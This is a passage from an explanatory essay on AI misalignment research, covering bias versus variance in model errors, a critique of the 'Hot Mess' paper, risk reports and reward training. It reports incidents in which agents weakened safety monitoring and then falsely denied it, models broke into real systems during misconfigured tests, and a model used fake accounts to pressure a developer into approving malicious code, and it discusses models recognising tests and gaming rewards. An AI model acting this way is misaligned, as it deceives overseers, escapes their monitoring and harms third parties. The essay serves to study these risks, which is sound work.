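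Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts still varied more, though they were about as accurate as the short ones.

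As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as scattered, or became slightly more so, on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

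Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. If the improved model in the table gave the average of four independent answers, its variance would fall to 0.25 and its total error to 1.25, so variance would make up 20% of the error. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the definition of incoherence. In the table, the improved model's answers are just as scattered as the mixed model's, but a larger share of its error comes from variance because it has less bias. By this measure, an almost perfect machine could count as very incoherent. The post also notes that in Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of questions. It argues that a weak model may be biased because it can't do the task,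 in which case the bias is no evidence of its goals.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and that they had overstated some of the implications. Another defended the main conclusion, arguing that a machine whose errors were mostly scattered would be less dangerous because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one occasion to the next.

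That is reassuring only about goals that nobody trained the model to have. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should get better at pursuing it, and Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in that case. Their results don't conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it acts on them.

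### Misconduct outside the laboratory

When an AI agent does something harmful, it may have a different goal from its developers, or it may have misread an instruction or made an error. Suppose an agent is told to remove whatever is slowing down a job, and it switches off the program monitoring it. We could run it 100 times with the same instruction and 100 times with an explicit order to leave the monitor alone. If it switched the monitor off 60 times without the order and twice with it, it had probably misunderstood. If it did so 60 times without the order and 55 times with it, it would look much more as if its goal was to switch the monitor off. If it did so three times in each case, the cause might be random error.

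Misreading an instruction and having a different goal would both count as bias in the study by Hägele and colleagues, since each produces the same result repeatedly. Even a test that uses an explicit order could miss a hidden goal, since an agent that wanted to escape monitoring might obey because it expected someone to check.

In 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on incidents involving its own agents. In two incidents described in October, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence in finishing a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though language models also say false things about their own actions by mistake.

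Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and given them access. An actor who fires a real gun after being told it is a prop is mistaken about the gun, and we learn little about whether the actor wants to hurt anyone. It would be more worrying if a model had seen that its targets were real and carried on.

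In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Only better training would give us reason to expect good behaviour when nobody is testing.

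Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for learning why they acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to examine a model's internal activity instead.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to a commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the models' training,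 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had access only to Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

If models pose little risk mainly because their abilities are limited, the low risk is weak evidence about their values, and it could rise as ability grows even if those values stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that both abilities and tendencies change suddenly in larger models.

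### Minds made from human writing

In today's language models, values and ability can vary separately to some extent. Developers can change how honest a model is, or how willing it is to commit blackmail, without much changing how well it solves problems. Changing one value without changing others is harder, and stronger models tend to have similar preferences, so some combinations of values and ability are much more common than others.

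The 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues compared are a narrow sample of possible minds. They learned from much of the same writing, so they are not independent of one another, and the researchers suspect this overlap is why their preferences converged. Minds of a different kind might not converge, or might converge on different preferences.

When training goes wrong, the characters that models fall into also come from human writing, which contains many traitors, blackmailers and tyrants but very few characters who care only about something like making paperclips. Models that turn bad after learning to write insecure code sound like film villains, as we would expect if training selects among characters the model already knows. We can't infer from this how easily training could produce a goal that no human character has had.

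The same background may explain why some models seem quite decent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection with what an average person would want. He thought the choice between them was close and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about future models.

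One reason to worry is that developers now do more of their training with rewards for completing tasks. AlphaZero learned chess entirely this way and found ideas that grandmasters lacked, but its aim was always to win, because the rules of chess define winning. Most work has no such rules, so developers have to choose what to reward, and a model may find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't prevent this. If a model gained most of its ability from rewards, its values might depend much less on human characters, and the experiments on today's models would then be a poor guide to those values.
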